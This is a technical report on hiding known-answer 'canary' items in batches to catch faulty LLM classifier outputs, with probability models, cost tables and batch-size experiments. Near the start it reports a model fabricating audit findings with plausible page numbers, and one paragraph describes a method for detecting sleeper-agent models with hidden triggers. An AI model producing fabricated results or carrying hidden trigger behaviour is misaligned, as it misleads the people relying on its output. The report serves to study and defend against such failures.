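# Must-pass canaries: checking language-model classifiers with known-answer items

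## What a must-pass canary is and how the check runs

A must-pass canary is a text whose correct label is known and unambiguous. An operator hides it among the other texts in a batch before a large language model classifies them. If the model labels the canary incorrectly, the operator rejects all the batch's labels and runs the batch again. The name refers to the birds that coal miners once carried underground to warn them of gas. The check targets replies that are complete and correctly formatted but wrong.

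Parekh, Ravinder and colleagues (2026) recorded a fault of this kind in *When Auditors Fabricate*. They planted errors in academic papers, kept a list of them, and asked Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro to find them. Across six batches of eight papers, the model found 4 of the 144 planted errors. It also reported errors that nobody had planted, including a "telepathic squirrel", and gave page numbers and reasons for each in the requested table format. Only a comparison with the list of planted errors showed that the results were worthless. The task was auditing, not classification, and batch size may not be the cause, since the model had found 15 of 21 errors in a batch of seven papers. The model had to fetch every paper from a web address, and a silent failure to do so would explain the result at least as well.

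### Sorting texts in batches

An LLM classifier is a large language model prompted to give each item one label from a fixed set. The prompt usually defines the labels and shows a few worked examples, and a program extracts the labels from the reply. The simplest setup uses a separate prompt for each item, so the operator pays for the same instructions every time. *Towards Cost-effective LLMs Routing with Batch Prompting* (2026) describes placing several items after a single copy of the instructions. With *b* items in the prompt, the instruction cost per item falls to 1/*b* of what it was.

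Pipal, Vogel and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs* that coding 100,000 texts on four variables takes 400,000 calls to a model at one text and one variable per call. Putting 25 texts in each prompt and requesting all four variables together reduces this to 4,000 calls and cuts token costs by more than 80%. Six of the eight models they tested lost less than two percentage points of accuracy at batch sizes up to 100. Batching therefore usually leaves the labels usable, and a check on each batch guards against the occasional bad one.

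A batch here means the group of items that the operator sends in one prompt and the model answers in one response. Providers also use "batch" for a discounted service that takes many separate prompts and returns the answers later. *Open-Weight LLMs Are Often Competitive with Commercial APIs* (2026) distinguishes the two. In the discounted service, each prompt gets its own response, so a canary in one prompt doesn't directly check the items in the others.

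This report uses a hypothetical job as its example. An operator has the titles and abstracts of 55,794 machine-learning conference papers and wants to find the ones about AI safety. The number of papers and the share about AI safety, 4.2%, come from a real 2026 project, but the batches and canaries are invented for the example. Researchers who screen abstracts for medical reviews have a similar task, though many evaluations of models on that task sent one abstract per call, according to *Batch Size Effects on Mid‐2025 State‐of‐the‐Art Large Language Model Performance*.

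The operator puts 20 abstracts in each prompt and asks for "yes" or "no" on each, which makes 2,790 batches. An average batch holds 0.84 safety papers. If the papers are in random order, the chance that a batch holds none is 0.958 to the twentieth power, or about 42%. Nearly 1,200 batches should therefore get all "no" answers, so such a reply isn't in itself a sign of trouble. But a model that answered "no" to everything would classify 95.8% of the papers correctly and still miss every safety paper.

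### Hallucinated labels

In general use, a hallucination is a fluent statement from a language model that has no basis in fact or in the text before it. A classifier returns labels rather than statements, so the word needs a narrower meaning here. A hallucinated label is one that the model produced without using the item's text.

Sometimes the model returns the same label regardless of the input. In *Steering LLMs Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (2026), researchers gave language models a moral questionnaire. NorMistral-7B, a Norwegian model, answered "1", a valid point on the scale, almost every time until the researchers added the Norwegian word for "Answer:" to the end of the prompt.

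The model can also lose its place in the list. Suppose it skips the fourth abstract in a batch of 20 and adds an extra "no" at the end. The reply still has 20 labels, but the labels for abstracts 5 to 20 are now assigned to abstracts 4 to 19. If abstract 12 was the only safety paper, its "yes" goes to abstract 11. The class counts look normal because the batch still has one "yes", and 18 of the 20 labels are right by luck. If the model instead adds a label for a text that was never in the batch, the later labels shift the other way.

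Faults like these are batch failures, which affect many items in a batch together. An item error is a wrong label on one item that gives no information about the others, as when the model misjudges a borderline abstract but labels the other nineteen correctly. The model will normally label the canary correctly too, so the batch will pass with the error in it. The value of the check therefore depends on how often errors are batch failures.

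### The procedure

The operator first chooses the canaries and fixes their labels, before any model has labelled them. A positive canary belongs to the class the operator is looking for, and a negative canary does not. In the example, an abstract about training language models not to deceive their users could be a positive canary, and an abstract about faster matrix multiplication could be a negative one. The job needs both kinds, because a model that answers "no" to every item will get every negative canary right.

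The Norwegian questionnaire study used the same two-sided design. It used two control items, one with an intended answer at the low end of a six-point scale and one at the high end. A model passed if it answered 3 or less on the first and 4 or more on the second, so a model that gave the same answer to both would fail. The study did not require the extreme answers, 1 and 6, because human respondents met that standard only 33% of the time. Similarly, a canary that a sound classifier often gets wrong would block good batches.

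Next, a program mixes the canaries into the batch. They have the same layout, length and kind of identifier as the real items, and nothing in the prompt marks them. If a canary stood out, the model might handle it differently from the real items, and its label would be poor evidence about theirs. The program keeps the list of canaries and their positions in a separate file. With one positive and one negative canary per batch, each prompt in the example contains 22 abstracts, and the whole job produces 5,580 extra labels, an increase of about 10%.

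When the reply arrives, the program checks its format and then the labels of the two canaries. If both labels are right, it accepts the batch. Otherwise it blocks the batch, and none of the 20 real labels goes into the results. It blocks the whole batch because a failed canary does not show which of the other labels are wrong. Correcting the canary's label would not help, because the correct label was already known.

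A blocked batch is re-evaluated, meaning it is run again, either unchanged or with a new order, batch size, prompt or model. Some blocks are false alarms, in which the model misclassifies a canary but labels the rest of the batch as well as usual. The operator limits the number of attempts, and a person labels or inspects whatever still fails.

Once a batch passes, the program removes the canaries from the results. In the example, each of the 2,790 batches contains a positive canary, and if these stayed in, they would outnumber the roughly 2,300 real safety papers.

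```
for each batch of 20 real items:
    accepted = false
    for attempt = 1 to max_attempts:
        canaries = one positive and one negative canary
        items    = shuffle(batch + canaries)    # same layout, neutral IDs
        reply    = classify(items)
        log(attempt, items, canaries, reply, model version, prompt, time)

        if reply does not parse, or an ID is missing, repeated or unknown,
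           or a label is outside the allowed set:
            continue                            # format failure
        if any canary has the wrong label:
            continue                            # canary failure: block

        store the labels of the real items only
        accepted = true
        break
    if not accepted:
        send batch to a person
```

The log holds every reply, including the blocked ones. The operator can use it to find a bad canary, one that repeatedly fails in batches where the other canary passes. A rise in failures over weeks can also be a sign of drift, a change in how the model labels the same items.

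Must-pass canaries differ from scored gold items, which are known-answer items, often hard ones, used to estimate an error rate. palewi.re's *Evaluation*, a chapter of a tutorial on LLM classifiers for journalists, shows the usual way to get such an estimate. The operator labels a random sample of 250 records by hand, runs the classifier on two-thirds of them and compares the answers. In the tutorial's example, the model was right on about 93% of 168 records. That figure is an average, so it cannot show whether a particular batch went wrong. A passed canary can't show much about accuracy on hard items, because the canary itself is easy. To measure errors in the finished labels, the operator needs a random audit, in which people check a random sample of the labels the model gave to real items.

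### What a format check finds and what it misses

Most pipelines already check the form of the reply, and with good reason. In *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, Verma (2026) had nine models from OpenAI and Anthropic return structured answers to questions and tested each reply against the rules stated in the prompt. Of 3,997 attempts, 1,126 (28.2%) failed. In 60.5% of the failures, the model had wrapped its answer in formatting marks that the parser did not accept. Only eight failures were caused by a value outside a permitted list. Claude Haiku 4.5 accounted for 878 of the failures, and without it the failure rate drops to 9.3%. Retrying with the error message fixed most failures, and 948 of 973 runs finished.

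Language-model classifiers sometimes return something other than a valid label. In *FLARE*, Madhavan, Antonie and Scott (2025) asked GPT-4 Turbo, now an old model, to sort 900 texts about elections into six kinds of manipulation. When the prompt included worked examples, 476 texts ended without a valid label, 337 of them because of the reply's format. For example, "Classification: Conspiracy" counted as a failure because of its first word. In *Zero-MELO* (2026), an experiment on recognising small gestures in video, two models returned at least one label outside the list for 0.79% to 7.89% of clips, although they were told to use the exact strings.

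Batching can make such failures much more frequent on particular tasks. In the political-science experiments in *Open-Weight LLMs Are Often Competitive with Commercial APIs*, with ten texts per prompt, Gemma 4 26B returned unusable output for 72% of the items in one task. In another task, Qwen3-30B failed on 51% of items and gpt-5.5 on 68%. In *Best of Both Worlds* (2026), the share of items without any prediction rose from 2.9% at ten items per prompt to 41.5% at fifty, yet the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, stayed at 82 or 83% throughout. Counting the labels is enough to catch this kind of failure, and a canary adds nothing.

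Replies that pass a format check can still have wrong content. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) gave 21 models a text, a question and a required data format, and scored form and content separately. GPT-5.4 met the format in 99.3% of cases and got 79.8% of the values right. In *ScrapeGraphAI-100k* (2026), human annotators reviewed 100 machine-written records that all satisfied their format by construction, and changed 272 of the 858 values (31.7%). Both figures come from extracting facts from documents, which is harder to score than a yes-or-no label. Singh and colleagues, for example, counted "United States" as an error where the key had "American". Many of the wrong values are probably errors on individual items, which a canary would also miss. The studies show that a valid format is weak evidence of correct content, but they don't estimate how many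 bad batches a canary would stop.

The classifier in palewi.re's *Bulk prompts*, an earlier chapter of the same tutorial, has this gap. It sorts payees in campaign-finance records into restaurants, bars, hotels and others, ten at a time. The program rejects any label that is not on the list and any reply with the wrong number of labels, then tries once more. It matches labels to payees only by position, so a shifted list of the right length would pass both checks but assign the Hyatt Regency's "Hotel" label to the video shop listed above it.

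A simple improvement is to have the model return each item's identifier beside its label. If the model skips an abstract, its identifier will usually be missing, and the format check will catch this. However, the identifier does not prove that the label beside it came from the right text, and it does not help detect a model that gives every item the same label.

| Fault in the reply | Format check | Must-pass canary |
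|---|---|---|
| Text that the program cannot parse | Finds it | Not needed |
| Label outside the allowed set | Finds it | Not needed |
| Item without a label | Finds it | Not needed |
| Same label on every item | Misses it | Finds it, given canaries of both classes |
| Shifted labels, correct number | Misses it | Finds it if the shift changes the canary's label |
| Wrong label on one real item | Misses it | Misses it |

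The condition on shifted labels matters when the class being sought is rare. After a shift, a canary gets its neighbour's label, which in the example is nearly always "no". A positive canary then fails and blocks the batch, but a negative canary passes despite the shift. A canary that comes before the skipped abstract keeps its own label, so it passes whatever its class.

### Published accounts and other meanings of "canary"

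Published accounts of must-pass canaries in LLM classification are scarce, and no study appears to have measured how many bad batches they stop. Known-answer items have been used for much longer to check human annotators. For language models, the evidence has to come from related practices and from experiments on how classifiers fail.

Microsoft's *Technical approach for classifying human-AI interactions at scale* describes how one large operator handles bad batches. The project classified hundreds of millions of Bing Chat conversations a week. When the engineers put ten conversations in one prompt, 15 to 20% of the subject labels changed between repeated runs of the same prompt. The remedy they describe is to have a model pick out the conversations it judges misclassified, using a second prompt, and then to classify those again. This method can find an error on any item, which a canary cannot,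 but it relies on another judgement by a language model instead of an answer the operator fixed beforehand.

The closest published use of the word "canary" comes from security research. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) describes a method for detecting models that behave normally until a hidden trigger activates them. The method adds two questions to each prompt, chosen at random from a pool of ten simple ones, such as the capital of France. A program compares the model's answers with four that the model gave earlier in its safe state and flags the response if they differ too much. Like the practice described here, the method inserts items with known answers in every prompt, but it has a different purpose and does not sort items into classes or rerun flagged prompts.

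"Canary" has other meanings elsewhere in AI. A canary string is a unique string of characters that benchmark makers put in their files so that developers can recognise the text and keep it out of training data. In privacy research, a canary is a distinctive record planted in sensitive data. *ContextLeak* (Choi, Cao and colleagues, 2025) adds such a record to the examples in a prompt half of the time, then tests whether the model's output reveals that the record was there. Guessing right only half of the time would mean no detectable leak. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026), the canary is a second model that scores the same inputs as the main classifier, and a disagreement between the two triggers an alarm.

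## Probability: what a passed or failed canary tells you

When a canary passes, the probability that the rest of the batch is sound depends on how often batches fail, and on how much more often the classifier gets a canary wrong in a failed batch than in a good one. The values below are illustrative assumptions, not measurements.

### The two-state model

Suppose each batch either fails, with probability *p*, or is good. The operator adds *k* canaries to each batch. The classifier mislabels each canary with probability *d* if the batch has failed and with a smaller probability *a* if the batch is good. Given the state of the batch, errors on different canaries are independent.

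A failed batch slips through only if the classifier gets all *k* canaries right, which happens with probability (1 − *d*)^*k*. The same reasoning gives the chance that a good batch passes. The detection rate *D* and the false-alarm rate *F* are therefore:

```
D = 1 - (1 - d)^k      share of failed batches that the check blocks
F = 1 - (1 - a)^k      share of good batches that the check blocks
```

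Both rates rise with *k*, so adding canaries catches more failures but also blocks more good batches. Clinical laboratories face the same trade-off when they measure control materials alongside patients' samples. Westgard, in *QC*, sets practical goals of detecting 90% of runs that contain an error and rejecting no more than 5% of sound ones. One common laboratory rule falsely rejects about 5% of runs with one control, 9% with two, 14% with three and 18% with four. The formula for *F* gives nearly the same figures when *a* is 5%.

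Bayes' rule then gives the chance that a batch has failed, once the operator knows the result of the check:

```
P(failed | blocked) = pD / (pD + (1 - p)F)
P(failed | passed)  = p(1 - D) / (p(1 - D) + (1 - p)(1 - F))
```

With *p* = 5%, *d* = 60%, *a* = 1% and *k* = 2, the check catches 84% of failed batches and blocks 2% of good ones. In the job with 2,790 batches, about 139 fail. The canaries block 117 of these and also 53 good batches, so about 69% of the alarms are real. The 2,620 batches that pass the check include 22 failed batches, so a pass lowers the chance that a batch has failed from 5% to about 0.9%.

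The effect on the labels is smaller. Suppose 3% of labels are wrong in a good batch and 40% in a failed one. Without canaries, the overall error rate is 0.95 × 3% + 0.05 × 40%, or about 4.9%. Among batches that pass, it is about 3.3%. If re-evaluation brings the blocked batches to the same quality, the number of wrong labels in the job falls from about 2,700 to 1,850. About 1,660 of the remaining errors are ordinary item errors in good batches, which canaries cannot remove.

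The share of alarms that are real depends heavily on *p*. If only one batch in 200 fails, the same two canaries still catch 84% of failures, but fewer than one alarm in five is real. An operator with a reliable classifier should therefore expect most blocked batches to be sound. The alarms are still worth acting on, because rerunning a batch of 20 abstracts takes little compute.

The closest published mathematics comes from distributed computing. Zhao and Lo, in *Result Verification and Trust-based Scheduling in Open Peer-to-Peer Cycle Sharing Systems*, studied projects that send calculations to other people's computers, some of which return false results. In their Quiz scheme, the client hides tasks with known answers in each package of work. It accepts the package only if all those answers are right, and otherwise discards the results and reschedules the tasks. Their formulas match the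 two-state model with *a* = 0, because they assume an honest computer never gets a quiz task wrong.

Zhao and Lo also let the rate of false results vary between computers. This matters for canaries too, because some batch failures are worse than others. Suppose that in half of the failed batches the classifier gets every canary wrong, and in the other half it gets only 20% wrong. The average is still 60%, but two canaries now miss 32% of failed batches instead of 16%. Using a single average value of *d* therefore overstates how many failures the check catches, although the missed batches are all of the milder kind and probably contain fewer wrong labels.

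### When a pass changes nothing

If the classifier mislabels canaries equally often in failed and good batches, then *d* = *a* and *D* = *F*. The chance of failure after a pass becomes:

```
p(1 - F) / (p(1 - F) + (1 - p)(1 - F)) = p
```

The factor 1 − *F* cancels, so the probability is the same as before the check. This holds for any number of canaries, and a block is as uninformative as a pass. Canaries can distinguish good batches from bad ones only if errors within a batch are correlated.

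Statisticians found this limit in factory inspection, where an inspector tests a sample from each lot to decide whether to accept it. Alexander Mood proved in 1943 that if every item has the same independent chance of being defective, the number of defects in the sample is independent of the number in the rest of the lot. *The Validity of Sampling Theory* (Barnett, 1991) rederives the theorem to correct an article that took it to mean that sampling is useless. The sample is still informative about the whole lot because it is part of the lot. With *n* items sampled from a lot of *N*, the correlation between the number of defects in the sample and the number in the lot is √(*n*/*N*). A canary lacks even this connection to the results, because the program removes it before storing the real labels.

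In *Sampling Plan for Incoming Material Inspection at Sanden*, a thesis on parts for car air conditioners, Puntel (1995) notes that if all lots are of the same quality, a sampling plan will accept some and reject others, and the accepted lots will be no better than the rejected ones. Likewise, rerunning blocked batches would be pointless if batch failures did not exist.

Inspection is useful because processes occasionally go wrong. Hald (1978), in *On the Statistical Theory of Sampling Inspection by Attributes*, used "outliers" to mean lots made while a process is out of control. In his simplest model, a producer who never had outliers should accept every lot without inspection. To guard against outliers, the producer has to sample every lot and will reject some normal ones. Batch failures are outliers in this sense, and to guard against them the operator needs canary labels and will get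 some false alarms.

The two-state model also assumes that a batch stays in one state throughout. A classifier that starts failing at the twelfth abstract will still label a canary in fifth place correctly. Vaughan (1994), in *The applicability of acceptance sampling with respect to process stability and control*, simulated the equivalent problem in a factory. When faults occurred intermittently, defects in the sample were typically correlated with defects in the rest of the lot. But if the state could change during production, a model with one fixed state per lot overstated that correlation. Vaughan concluded that sampling was generally ineffective for processes already under statistical control, even though the correlation was not zero. Similarly, *d* may exceed *a* by too little to make canaries worth using.

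Canaries can't distinguish between batches when a bias affects them all equally. In *MultiSoc-4D*, Pramanik, Antu and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok label more than 58,000 Bengali social-media comments. The instructions told the models to answer "No" when they were unsure whether a comment was hateful or sarcastic. Against a human-calibrated reference, the models missed 79% of the hateful comments and 75% of the sarcastic ones. Comparing the models' answers would have given false reassurance, because they often agreed as a result of all answering "No" so often. On sarcasm, Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was close to zero.

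Positive canaries might have exposed this bias through a high failure rate over the whole job, but they could not have shown which batches to rerun. Blatant canaries might not have exposed the bias at all, because the models may have recognised blatant hate speech while missing the subtler comments.

An operator can test whether errors tend to occur in the same batch by placing two canaries of the same class in each batch of a trial run. With the values in the worked example, the classifier gets any given canary wrong in 3.95% of batches. If errors were unrelated, it would get both wrong in about 0.16% of batches, or 4 in 2,790. Under the two-state model, in which failures are shared, it would get both wrong in about 1.8%, or 50 in 2,790. A difference that large would be easy to see in the log. Pairing a positive canary with a negative one would not work, because a classifier that repeats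 one label never gets both wrong.

### Why the batch needs a canary of each class

The formula for *D* counts each additional canary as another chance to catch a failure. But adding negative canaries doesn't help catch a classifier that answers "no" to everything, because it passes all of them.

Without a positive canary, the fault is hard to see in the example job because about 42% of sound batches should get all "no" answers anyway. If 5% of batches fail this way and the classifier makes no other errors, then by Bayes' rule a batch with all "no" answers has only an 11% chance of having failed.

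The overall error rate gives little warning either. In the worked example, a constant "no" is wrong for only 4.2% of items on average, compared with 3% in a good batch. But if 5% of batches failed this way, the job would lose about 115 of its roughly 2,300 safety papers. For a rare class, the main benefit of the check may be the positives it saves, which have little effect on overall accuracy.

Guo and Yuan (2026), in *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning*, studied "label collapse", in which a model gives the same label whatever the text, in five language models with 8 to 9 billion parameters. Each prompt contained a few labelled examples and one text to classify. The researchers tried 20 pairs of label words and used 200 texts per condition. All five models collapsed on some pairs. With eight examples in the prompt and "yes" and "no" as the labels, Llama-3-8B-Instruct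 and Qwen3.5-9B-Base answered "yes" almost every time.

The choice of label words had a large effect when Guo and Yuan kept the same sentiment examples and changed only the labels. With "kind" and "cruel", Llama-3 labeled 99% of texts "kind" and Qwen3.5 labeled 100%. With "strong" and "weak", they labeled 59% and 48% "strong", respectively. A pair of labels that looks harmless to the operator can therefore cause the fault.

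A collapsed model scores about 50% on a test with equal numbers of each class, which looks like poor performance on a hard task. Guo and Yuan recommend measuring how strongly the model favours one label word over the other for each text, which requires access to the model's internal scores. Checking a canary of each class requires only the finished labels.

The study used small models and gave them one text per prompt, so it doesn't show how often large commercial models collapse, or whether they do so in occasional batches. The collapse also depended on the particular combination of model, labels and examples. A batched job with such a combination would collapse in every batch, and the canaries would block them all. The operator would then need to change the labels or the prompt, since an unchanged rerun would probably fail again.

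A classifier can also return varied labels that are unrelated to the texts. Suppose it answers "yes" with probability *q* regardless of the abstract. It gets the positive canary right with probability *q* and the negative one with probability 1 − *q*, so both pass with probability *q*(1 − *q*). This probability is at most 25%, reached when *q* is one half. One canary of each class therefore blocks at least 75% of batches with random labels, and two of each class block at least 93.75%.

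A classifier that answered "yes" to a random 4.2% of abstracts, the usual share of positives, would produce plausible totals, but both canaries would pass only 4% of the time. Nearly all of the failures would involve the positive canary, which also catches a classifier that always answers "no". The negative canary guards against a classifier that answers "yes" too often.

Any two canaries with different correct labels will catch a classifier that always gives the same answer, because that answer can match at most one of them. If the task has more than two labels, the pair may miss a classifier that has stopped using a third label, so the operator needs a canary for every label that matters to the result.

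### How many canaries to use

The table extends the worked example to other numbers of canaries. It assumes that the operator reruns each blocked batch until it passes, and that each rerun behaves like a fresh batch. Repeated runs of the same prompt may be less independent than that.

| Canaries per batch of 20 | Failed batches caught | Good batches blocked | Chance of failure after a pass | Wrong labels overall | Canaries as a share of each prompt's items | Extra labels per further error removed |
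|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 5.0% | 4.85% | 0% | – |
| 1 | 60% | 1.0% | 2.1% | 3.77% | 4.8% | 9 |
| 2 | 84% | 2.0% | 0.9% | 3.32% | 9.1% | 17 |
| 3 | 94% | 3.0% | 0.3% | 3.13% | 13.0% | 38 |
| 4 | 97% | 3.9% | 0.1% | 3.05% | 16.7% | 92 |

The last column counts both the canaries and the labels that the operator has to request again when a batch is blocked. The first canary removes about 600 errors, the second about 250 and the fourth only about 40, while each adds roughly 4,000 to 5,000 labels. Under these assumptions, two or three canaries are a sensible choice, and three would meet both of Westgard's goals. In practice, one canary would do worse than the table shows because it covers only one class.

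If each canary has a chance *d* of catching a failed batch, the operator needs at least ln(*m*)/ln(1 − *d*) canaries to let through no more than a share *m* of failed batches. With *m* = 10%, the operator needs three canaries if *d* is 60% and seven if *d* is 30%. This number does not depend on batch size, so larger batches need fewer canaries per real item.

With *n* real items and *k* canaries in a prompt, the canaries make up *k*/(*n* + *k*) of the items. Two canaries make up 9.1% of a batch with 20 real items and 2% of one with 100. But in the larger batch, an undetected failure can spoil up to 100 labels instead of 20, and a false alarm means paying for 100 labels again. The canaries' share of the bill also depends on their length. Each canary adds its own text to the prompt but no second copy of the instructions, so shorter canaries cost less, although they must still resemble the real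 items.

Crowdsourcing projects have used similar proportions. In the *Swift Linked Data Miner* (2017) experiment, each set of questions contained one test question, and the researchers discarded a worker's other answers in the set if the worker got it wrong. The correct answer was "Yes" for some test questions and "No" for others, so workers couldn't consistently pass by always giving the same answer. The paper cites a recommendation that test questions make up 10 to 20% of the data, which is practical advice rather than the result of a calculation about failure rates.

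Theory on control questions has mostly addressed a different problem. Liu, Steyvers and Ihler, in *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing*, asked how many known-answer items to give workers who estimate quantities such as prices. Each worker may guess too high or too low, and the control items allow the researcher to measure this bias and subtract it. In their simplest model, a worker answers *ℓ* items, of which *k* are controls. The expected squared error is then proportional to:

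```
(1 + 1/k) / (l - k)          where l is the number of items per worker
```

With more controls, the researcher can measure the bias better, which shrinks the first factor, but gets fewer answers about the items of interest, which shrinks the denominator. The best number of controls is close to √*ℓ*, and the exact formula gives 4 controls for 22 items and 9 for 100. If the researcher estimates the workers' biases and the unknown quantities together, the answers to ordinary items also help measure the bias, so the best number is usually smaller, about *ℓ* divided by the square root of the number of unknown items.

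Liu and colleagues tested the rules on 155 students' estimates of the prices of 80 household goods and on 386 people's forecasts for 245 American football games. The rules fitted the football data well, but the best number of controls for the price data was usually higher than predicted. When they deliberately used the wrong statistical model on simulated data, the joint method needed almost half of all items to be controls.

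*The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) repeats the square-root result as a rule of thumb for estimation tasks. The rule shouldn't be applied to must-pass canaries, because an operator who blocks a batch isn't measuring a bias to correct the remaining labels. The number of canaries needed depends on *d*, not on √*ℓ*. The rule is more relevant to scored gold items, though it was derived for numerical estimates, not class labels.

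### What a long run of passes shows

If all *n* canaries in a job pass, the operator can put an upper limit of about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence, on the rate at which the classifier gets such items wrong. If the true rate is *x*, the chance of no errors in *n* independent trials is (1 − *x*)^*n*, which falls to 5% when *x* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, for series of more than 30 cases.

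If all 5,580 canaries in the example passed, the rule would give an upper 95% limit of about 0.05% on the error rate for items like the canaries. The error rate on the real abstracts could still be 3%, because they include borderline cases that nobody would choose as canaries. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) states that the answers to questions that monitor annotators should be certain, and that the questions should follow the same distribution as the other items. These requirements conflict when some real items are ambiguous, and must-pass canaries then meet only the first.

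Two canaries in the same batch are also exposed to the same batch failure, so they aren't independent trials. To put an upper limit on the rate of batch failure, the operator should count batches and then allow for the failures that the canaries miss. If none of 2,790 batches triggers an alarm, the upper limit on the alarm rate is 3/2,790, or 0.11%. Dividing by the assumed detection rate of 84% gives a limit of about 0.13% on the rate of batch failure. That second limit is only as reliable as the assumed value of *d*. If the classifier fails in a way that the canaries never catch, a record with no alarms puts no limit on how often that failure occurs.

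After a short trial of 40 batches without an alarm, the same calculation gives a much higher upper limit of about 9%, which doesn't exclude the 5% failure rate in the worked example. An operator also shouldn't treat the 9% as an estimate of the failure rate. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) warn that using upper 95% limits for the sake of caution can backfire in later predictions or decisions. They recommend combining the clean record with what is already known about the failure rate, and using the full range of uncertainty in the decision. An operator budgeting for reruns could start with the failure rate in earlier jobs that used the same classifier.

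## Experiments on batch size and order: whether errors come in batches, and where to place canaries

Canaries can distinguish good batches from bad ones only if a classifier's errors tend to fall in the same batches. Most experiments on batched classification report average accuracy, which is the same whether 100 errors fall in 100 different batches or in five. A few contain indirect evidence of clustering, and others show how large a batch can be and which positions in it are risky.

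### Screening abstracts in batches of 1 to 790

The experiment closest to the example job is *Batch Size Effects on Mid‐2025 State‐of‐the‐Art Large Language Model Performance*. The researchers took 790 titles and abstracts from a Cochrane systematic review of medical evidence on stem-cell treatment after heart attacks. Of these, 93 (11.8%) were relevant. In July and August 2025, they asked four models to include or exclude each one, with 1, 10, 25, 50, 100, 150, 200, 400 or 790 abstracts per prompt. They ran every combination of model and batch size ten times, and resent a prompt up to three times if the reply had the wrong format.

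They shuffled the abstracts once and kept that order throughout. At any one batch size, each abstract therefore had the same position and neighbours in all ten runs, so the results can't separate the effect of position from the difficulty of the abstract.

In the table, sensitivity is the share of relevant abstracts that the model included, and specificity is the share of irrelevant ones that it excluded.

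| Model | Sensitivity | Specificity | Smallest batch that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | At least 0.99 up to 400 per prompt, 0.98 at 790 | 0.95 at 100, 0.96 at 150 | None |
| GPT-5 | 0.95 at 1, then 0.97–0.99 up to 200 | 0.98–0.99 | 400 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.99 at 100, 0.88 at 200, 0.48 at 400 | 0.96–0.98 up to 200, 0.92 at 400 | 790 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.85 at 1, 0.95 at 100, 0.98 at 200 | 0.94 at 10, 0.93 at 100 | 790 |

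At 400 abstracts per prompt, GPT-5 returned no valid table, so an operator would notice the failure without a canary. GPT-5 mini's failure at that size is more worrying because it returned a valid table every time but missed 52% of the relevant abstracts. A positive canary as hard to classify as the average relevant abstract would have failed in about half of those batches, while a negative canary would usually have passed.

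The safe batch size varies with the model and the task. In the tweet-coding experiment by Pipal and colleagues, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano lost 27 to 36 percentage points at batch sizes of 250 and above. *Towards Cost-effective LLMs Routing with Batch Prompting* reports that the performance of Qwen3 models fell sharply as batches grew from 1 to 64 questions, with the smallest model affected most.

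Small batches do little harm on average and sometimes help. With ten texts per prompt, the average F1 of the five local models in *Open-Weight LLMs Are Often Competitive with Commercial APIs* changed by between −0.023 and +0.010. In more than half of the configurations in *Navigating the Prompt Space* (2026), GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash were most accurate with more than one text per prompt. A batch of 20 is within the range that most of these models handled well.

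The number of items seems to matter more than their length. In *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing*, Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026) asked models to label many items and give a total. Padding each item with irrelevant sentences more than doubled its length but barely changed the success rate. An operator should therefore limit the number of abstracts per prompt as well as the total length.

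### Single abstracts compared with batches of 20

*Class Imbalance and Batch Effects in LLM-Based Screening for Systematic Reviews* (Hida, Ribeiro and Hida, 2026) tested Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-5 mini on 6,642 abstracts from five software-engineering reviews. Each prompt contained either one abstract or 20, and both sizes were tested with and without a sentence stating what share of the studies was relevant.

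Stating the share changed between 0.9% and 2.3% of Llama's decisions on single abstracts, depending on the review, and none in batches. Batching changed far more, on average 16.0% of Llama's decisions and 5.7% of GPT-5 mini's. Each condition ran only once, so some of these changes may be ordinary variation between runs.

The direction of the change depended on how balanced the review was. The table gives the net percentage-point change in the share of abstracts each model included when it received batches instead of single abstracts.

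| Relevant studies in the review | Llama-3.3-70B | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|
| 2.9% | +7.8 | −0.7 |
| 3.5% | +4.3 | +0.6 |
| 10.5% | +3.5 | −0.3 |
| 17.4% | +10.5 | +6.0 |
| 53.0% | −25.3 | −11.0 |

Batching made Llama include more abstracts in the four imbalanced reviews, and made both models include fewer in the balanced one. This may be because a model that sees 20 abstracts together tends to include a moderate share of them. The experiment could not test this explanation, and it had only one balanced review.

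Many of the changes did not show up in average scores. In the review where 3.5% of studies were relevant, batching raised Llama's F2 score, which weights recall more than precision, from 0.37 to 0.46, although 85 decisions got worse and 29 improved. The score rose because the 29 were relevant studies that the model had previously missed.

This kind of bias probably affects most batches in a job, so canaries would not show which ones to rerun. An operator can check for it before the job starts by having the model label a sample of items both one at a time and in batches, much as Hida and colleagues recommend.

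### Whether errors fall in the same batch

No published experiment appears to have measured how strongly errors correlate within batches of a fixed size. Hida and colleagues warn that decisions from the same prompt may be correlated, which would make their own margins of error too narrow, but they did not measure the correlation.

The confidence intervals in the 790-abstract experiment allow a rough check. Each interval comes from the spread of results over ten runs. If errors on different abstracts were unrelated, that spread could not be much larger than the binomial value:

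```
SD between runs, from the interval    = half-width x sqrt(10) / 2.26
SD if errors are unrelated, at most   = sqrt(p(1 - p) / n)

p = mean sensitivity or specificity
n = 93 relevant or 697 irrelevant abstracts
```

A larger spread means that errors clustered in some runs. The calls shared no memory, so the clustering most likely occurred within particular replies.

| Model and abstracts per prompt | Measure | Mean | SD between runs | Maximum if errors are unrelated |
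|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 1 | Sensitivity | 0.85 | About 0.01 or less | 0.04 |
| GPT-5 mini, 100 | Sensitivity | 0.99 | Under 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 100 | Sensitivity | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| GPT-5 mini, 200 | Sensitivity | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
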